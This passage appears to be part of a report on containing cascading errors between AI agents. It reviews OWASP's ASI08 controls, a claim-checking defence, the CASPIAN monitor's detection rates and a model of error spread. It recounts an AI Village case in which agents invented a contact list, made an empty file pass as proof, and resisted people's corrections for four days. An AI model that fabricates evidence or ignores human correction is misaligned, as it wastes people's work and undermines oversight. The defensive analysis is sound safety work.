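The defence in *From Spark to Fire* is a program that intercepts every message between agents, splits it into individual claims, and compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that the record supports and sends back those that contradict it for the sender to rewrite. The operator chooses one of three modes for claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. Speed passes them on with a warning label, Balanced verifies those from influential agents, and Strict verifies all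 of them.

The researchers tested it on three frameworks and compared it with self-reflection before each message, AGrail (which checks whole messages), and CFG (which checks whether one agent may hand work to another).

| Defence | Final results free of the error | Usable results free of the error | Tokens per usable, error-free result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
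| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| CFG | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

AGrail and CFG often kept the error out by preventing the system from finishing its work. The new defence did much better, but the abstract's figure of "at least 89%" is an average. With LangGraph, Speed mode kept out only 58.3% of the errors that cited company policy. The defence also verified claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built, and a company may have nothing comparable to check a claim about what Finance approved last week. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the blocking and rollback, only 3.1% of results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

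Planting an error shows how far it can spread, but not how often errors arise in normal use. MAST (2025) examined more than 1,600 traces, or records of what multi-agent systems did. As Xie and colleagues summarise it, the study sorted failures into 14 types under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Weak delegation and ambiguous instructions were recurring causes. MAST supports OWASP's concern about handovers between agents, but it does not measure how errors spread, and the systems it examined are now old.

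*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, identifies three factors that make cascades more likely. The first is handing over work in ordinary language, which lets an agent word an error in many ways that appear valid. A form with a required field for the approval number would have exposed the missing approval in the refund case, unless the model invented a number too. The second is using the same model for several agents, which are then likely to share blind spots. The third is a task verification gap, in which each agent checks its own part but none compares the result with the original request.

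Barrak studied a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. A second opinion from another model is therefore a weaker check than it seems, and one from the same model is probably weaker still.

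Using different models does not guarantee that a fault will be contained either. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for it, more than eight hours of work each, and resisted correction from people who repeatedly told them it did not exist. No attacker was involved. The harm was limited to wasted time, but agents with access to a payment system could have done more.

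Some sources give a much more dramatic figure, claiming that one compromised agent poisoned 87% of downstream decisions within four hours. Intelligibberish's *Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail Up to 87% of the Time* (2026) uses it in two incompatible ways. In its title, 87% is how often multi-agent systems fail, but in its text it is the share of downstream decision-making that a cascade can compromise in four hours. The passage describes no experiment and cites no primary report with a method. The four-hour limit also means little unless we know how often the agents act. In one of Xie and colleagues' systems, the error had reached most agents by the second message step, but agents that exchange one message a day could not get that far in four hours. Without a traceable study behind it, the 87% figure is not a sound basis for estimating risk.

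## The controls OWASP proposes to limit the spread between agents

The final ASI08 entry has ten guidelines. Will Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* quotes all ten and compares them with Biotrackr, his side project, in which a single agent answers questions about health data. Many of the guidelines come from ordinary reliability engineering, which deals well with a service that stops responding but less well with an agent that passes on a well-formed false answer.

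### Limits on reach

OWASP first recommends fault tolerance, which means the system should assume "availability failure" of the models, the agents' components and outside sources. For example, if the flight search stops responding, the travel agent should stop waiting after a set time and report that it has no flight data. Otherwise the outage can lead to false content, as in one of Velida's scenarios, where a timeout cuts a reply short and the model fills the gap with invented figures.

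This doesn't help with the false €280 hotel allowance, which arrives on time and in the right format. SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM* paraphrases the guideline more broadly, as assuming that components may "fail or be manipulated". That is a better assumption, but timeouts and retries don't protect against manipulation.

OWASP's next guideline is to isolate agents using sandboxes, separate networks, the fewest permissions each agent needs, and mutual authentication, in which both sides of a connection prove who they are. If the planning agent can message the booking agent but not the expenses agent, a false allowance reaches one fewer agent. Authentication is less useful here because the false allowance does come from the planning agent, so it would pass the check.

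OWASP also proposes giving agents short-lived credentials for one task at a time and checking every high-impact tool call against a written rule. The booking agent might get permission to book one trip for one traveller, and the permission would end with the booking. The agent then couldn't use that permission to carry out a faulty plan left over from last week. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* describes a similar vendor design, in which a credential expires when its task ends.

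### Checks before action

A policy engine is a program outside the agents that decides whether an action may go ahead. OWASP wants one between planning and execution, so that a corrupt plan doesn't lead directly to harm. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes an open-source example, the Agent Governance Toolkit, which sits between an agent and its tools. It can allow each tool call, deny it or require approval.

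Such an engine applies fixed rules, so it is unaffected by phrases like "verified by admin", which made false claims much more persuasive to the agents in Xie and colleagues' experiments. But it needs reliable facts. In the example of the shop whose planner invented Finance's approval of mass refunds, the engine would have to look for the approval in Finance's own records. If it only checked that the plan's approval field was filled in, the refunds would go through.

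Checking calls one at a time also misses harmful combinations. OWASP gives the example of an agent that retrieves sensitive data with one tool and then puts it in a reply visible to a user. Each step may be allowed on its own. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) argues that guardrails on individual tools cannot deal with this problem, so the engine has to take earlier steps into account.

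The fifth guideline, on what agents pass to each other, recommends "checkpoints, governance agents, or human review" for high-risk outputs. A governance agent reviews other agents' work. OWASP offers these as alternatives, but they provide different evidence. A checkpoint can compare the allowance with the travel policy, and a person can phone Finance. A governance agent without access to the policy or Finance can only judge whether the claim looks plausible.

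### Automatic stops

Two guidelines limit the damage even if nobody knows that a claim is false. One is to detect commands that spread unusually fast and slow or pause them. The other is to limit the blast radius, the extent of the damage one fault can do, with quotas, caps on progress and circuit breakers. A circuit breaker automatically stops calls or actions once they pass a set limit.

If the shop had capped refunds at 100 an hour, it would have lost €5,000 in the first hour instead of €300,000. In a genuine product recall, the cap would also make customers wait for refunds until somebody raised the cap. That delay seems acceptable when the payments are hard to reverse.

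A limit on position size would have helped the trading firm, provided that none of the agents could change it. Limiting the agents' speed would not have helped, because each of the four did its normal job once.

The term "circuit breaker" can also mislead. In ordinary software, a circuit breaker usually counts failed calls. In Henderson and Nagpal's draft, it is a checkpoint at every handover that checks an output's meaning, fit with the goal and compliance with policy. A false approval leads to thousands of successful calls, so a breaker that counts failures would let them all through. A company could install a standard circuit breaker, mark the guideline as met and have no protection against false content.

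### Detection and learning

Drift is a gradual departure from an agreed baseline. OWASP recommends comparing agents' decisions with that baseline and flagging slow deterioration. SecureFlag also applies this to oversight, where the warning sign is more approvals and fewer checks over time. The baseline has to come from a period when the system worked properly. If the travel company sets it after three months of €280 hotels, a return to €180 would look like an anomaly.

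OWASP's most demanding proposal is to replay the past week's recorded actions in an isolated copy of the live system, which it calls a digital twin. The replay has to stay within preset limits on damage before a company gives its agents more freedom. In his sketch of this test, Velida would instead feed the recorded user messages to the changed agent and see what it does. Re-running the recorded actions tests whether the surrounding system contains them, but only Velida's version shows whether a new model would choose different actions.

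The last guideline is to keep time-stamped logs of messages, policy decisions and results. The logs should be tamper-evident, so that any alteration shows, and tied to each agent's cryptographic identity. They should also record which earlier outputs led to each action, known as lineage. Without it, the shop's staff would have to work out for themselves which payments, emails and accounts relied on the invented approval.

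*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* proposes an audit rule for ASI08 that uses such records to follow a fault forward from agent to agent and trace it back to where it entered. The paper tests the rule on one constructed case, in which an attacker altered the goal sent to one of three agents and the change spread to another.

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside the agents. After every turn, it estimates how strongly each agent influences the others through messages, memory, tools and actions, and it raises an alarm when that influence grows and begins to reinforce itself. With a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 86.8% of attacks on systems built with the AutoGen framework. The tests used planted attacks, so they don't show how well it would catch errors that arise without an attacker.

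### What changed from the draft

Henderson and Nagpal's first version, from 20 September 2025, already had ten measures. Seven of them survive in some form. The final list adds fault tolerance, replay and logging, and it no longer has separate guidelines for three things:

- **Memory integrity:** append-only storage, records of where entries came from, and rollback. Playbook 2 covers much of this.
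- **Fail-safes:** agents reject incoherent or out-of-range data, and stop or ask for confirmation when something departs seriously from the plan.
- **"Four-eyes approval":** a second agent verifies a critical action before the first may carry it out.

The loss of the fail-safes is the most regrettable, because a rule to stop when in doubt is easy to implement and understand. Losing four-eyes approval matters less. The practice comes from banking, where the second reviewer is another person, who may know different things and can get into trouble for signing carelessly. A second agent with the same model and the same documents is a much weaker check. The final list also still allows governance agents, which preserve part of the idea.

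The draft also called for fault injection, introducing faults on purpose and watching how they spread. Replay is a weaker test in one respect, because it covers only faults that have already happened. If no planner invented an approval last week, replaying last week's records can't show what would happen if one did. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) argues for fault injection in general because many communication faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. It also lists tools for injecting faults into agents, including AgentChaos, which alters the model's responses, and MAS-FIRE, which includes communication faults in a broader classification of what can go wrong in multi-agent systems. A company could inject faults into its own system with and without a given control, and it would learn more from the comparison than from the list of controls.

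### How much a check has to catch

A small calculation shows why the quality of a check matters so much. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from OWASP.

Suppose each wrong output reaches k = 3 other agents, and each of them acts on it with probability q = 0.5, producing a new wrong output. Each error then leads to kq = 1.5 new errors on average at the next step. The expected number of new errors at step n is (kq)ⁿ, so at the fourth step it is 1.5⁴, or about 5. If a check catches a share c of the wrong outputs before other agents act on them, each error leads to only 1.5 × (1 − c) new errors on average.

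| Case | New errors per error | Expected new errors at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Check catches 60% | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Check catches 20% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Check catches 20%, and each output reaches two agents | 0.8 | 0.41 |

The errors die out if each one leads to fewer than one new error on average, so in this example the check has to catch more than a third of them. A checker with the same blind spots as the agents it checks might catch only 20%, and the number of errors would still grow, though more slowly. A weak check can be enough if isolation also reduces the number of agents each output reaches, as in the last row.

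The calculation assumes that every agent is equally likely to act on an error, that each error reaches agents it hasn't reached before, and that nobody corrects errors later. It also ignores true outputs that the check stops by mistake. The results are averages, so a single case can go very differently. For example, even without a check, there is a one in eight chance that none of the first three agents acts on the error.

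The most doubtful assumption is that the check has an independent chance of catching a false claim at every step. If the agents repeat the same claim, a checker that accepts it once will probably accept it again. In the extreme case, a check with a 60% catch rate stops 60% of false claims the first time and never stops the other 40%. The expected number of new errors at the fourth step is then 0.4 × 5.1, or about 2, rather than 0.13. Two checks that use different evidence are therefore more useful than the same check repeated at every handover.

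### Agents that check other agents

The tests of CASPIAN included several simpler methods, which give some idea of how well models catch cascades. At the same false alarm rate, a model that judged one turn at a time caught 41.2% of the attacks on AutoGen systems. It caught 61.2% when it could see the last ten turns and 71.3% when it could see the complete record, which was available only after the run had ended. Three filters that look for malicious content in messages caught between 28% and 36%.

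These figures are for whole attacks, so they can't be used as c in the calculation above. But they suggest that a governance agent needs to see more than the latest message. This is a problem for four-eyes approval as Henderson and Nagpal describe it, because a second agent that sees only the proposed action has little information to judge it by.

### One developer's attempt

Velida's account of Biotrackr is useful because he reports what he left out.

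| Guideline | What Biotrackr has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tolerance | Timeouts, retries, saved results, clear error messages | A check that the model is reachable |
| Isolation | A gateway in front of the data services, narrow database permissions, limits on computing power | Nothing he identifies |
| Short-lived tool access | Credentials that typically last an hour, checks on inputs | Credentials for each call, written policy rules |
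| Independent policy engine | Fixed instructions, a fixed set of 12 tools, limits at the gateway | The engine itself |
| Output validation and human approval | An instruction to refer users to a doctor for medical advice | Automatic validation, human approval |
| Rate limits and monitoring | 100 calls a minute, tracing of requests | Alerts, automatic pauses |
| Blast-radius limits | A circuit breaker, caps on the size of data requests | A budget for each conversation |
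| Drift monitoring | Records of tool use | A baseline, alerts |
| Replay in a copy | Stored conversations, checks before deployment | The replay |
| Tamper-evident logs | Detailed logs, a verifiable agent identity | Protection against changes, lineage |

Velida could easily add the controls that cloud services and programming libraries already provide. He added a rate limiter, retries, a circuit breaker and two kinds of timeout with one line of code. The gaps are mostly in controls that require someone to decide what the agent should do, such as a policy engine, a baseline or a test of its answers. He left out the replay because of its cost.

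He estimates how much the easy parts would save if a data service started refusing requests. Without controls, the agent might make 50 tool calls and use about $2 of model time before the user sees an error. With them, it would stop after three attempts and spend about $0.01. These are rough estimates for an imagined failure, but it is plausible that retries would become expensive, because the agent sends the whole conversation back to the model each time.

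Velida's choices are sensible for a single-user project, but they offer little guidance on limiting spread between agents because Biotrackr has only one. A company could copy everything he built and still send out the refunds. Velida writes that an independent policy engine becomes critical once agents can call other agents.

### Missing thresholds, cost and tired reviewers

OWASP's guidelines refer to "high-impact" tool calls, "high risk" outputs and "predefined" limits without giving any numbers, so Velida had to supply his own. For example, he suggests an alert when more than half of the calls to the data services fail, and a block on any update that raises the number of tool calls per turn by more than 20%. Another developer could choose 80% and 200% and follow the guidelines just as well.

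OWASP can reasonably leave out specific numbers, because a bank and a corner shop need different limits on refunds, but this doesn't justify the lack of a pass criterion. OWASP could ask every organisation to write down its own limits, plant a fault, and show that the system stops the fault before it exceeds those limits.

A more practical objection is that controls can add cost and delay. A governance agent adds a model call for every output it reviews, and the strictest defence that Xie and colleagues tested used nearly three times as many tokens per good result as the fastest. But CASPIAN added less than 1% to running time, and a cap on refunds costs almost nothing to run. The expensive checks make most sense where an output will reach many agents or lead to something irreversible. For example, the travel company can let its agents search for flights unchecked and look up the allowance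 only before they pay.

Human approval is the hardest control to scale. Suppose a company's agents send 500 actions a day for approval, and a proper check takes four minutes. The checks would take 33 hours a day, enough work for more than four full-time reviewers. With only one reviewer, most actions would wait or get a few seconds' attention. Cloudflare warns that asking a person to approve every step leads to fatigue and "reflexive clicking". OWASP lists this problem as threat T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop, which an attacker can cause deliberately by flooding reviewers with requests.

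Automatic detection reduces the work for human reviewers but doesn't remove it. If a company has 1,000 runs a day and 10 of them are real cascades, a monitor with CASPIAN's rates would raise about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones each day. OWASP and Cloudflare both give the usual advice to reserve human review for the decisions that matter most. This works only if those decisions can be reliably identified without a person. A single approval of 6,000 refunds is easy to identify by its total, but 6,000 separate refunds of €50 may each look too small to need review.

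The reviewer also needs information to check what the agents claim. Even with plenty of time, a reviewer may well approve a request for refunds marked "Finance approved". A link to the entry in Finance's records, or a warning that no such entry exists, would make the decision quicker and better.
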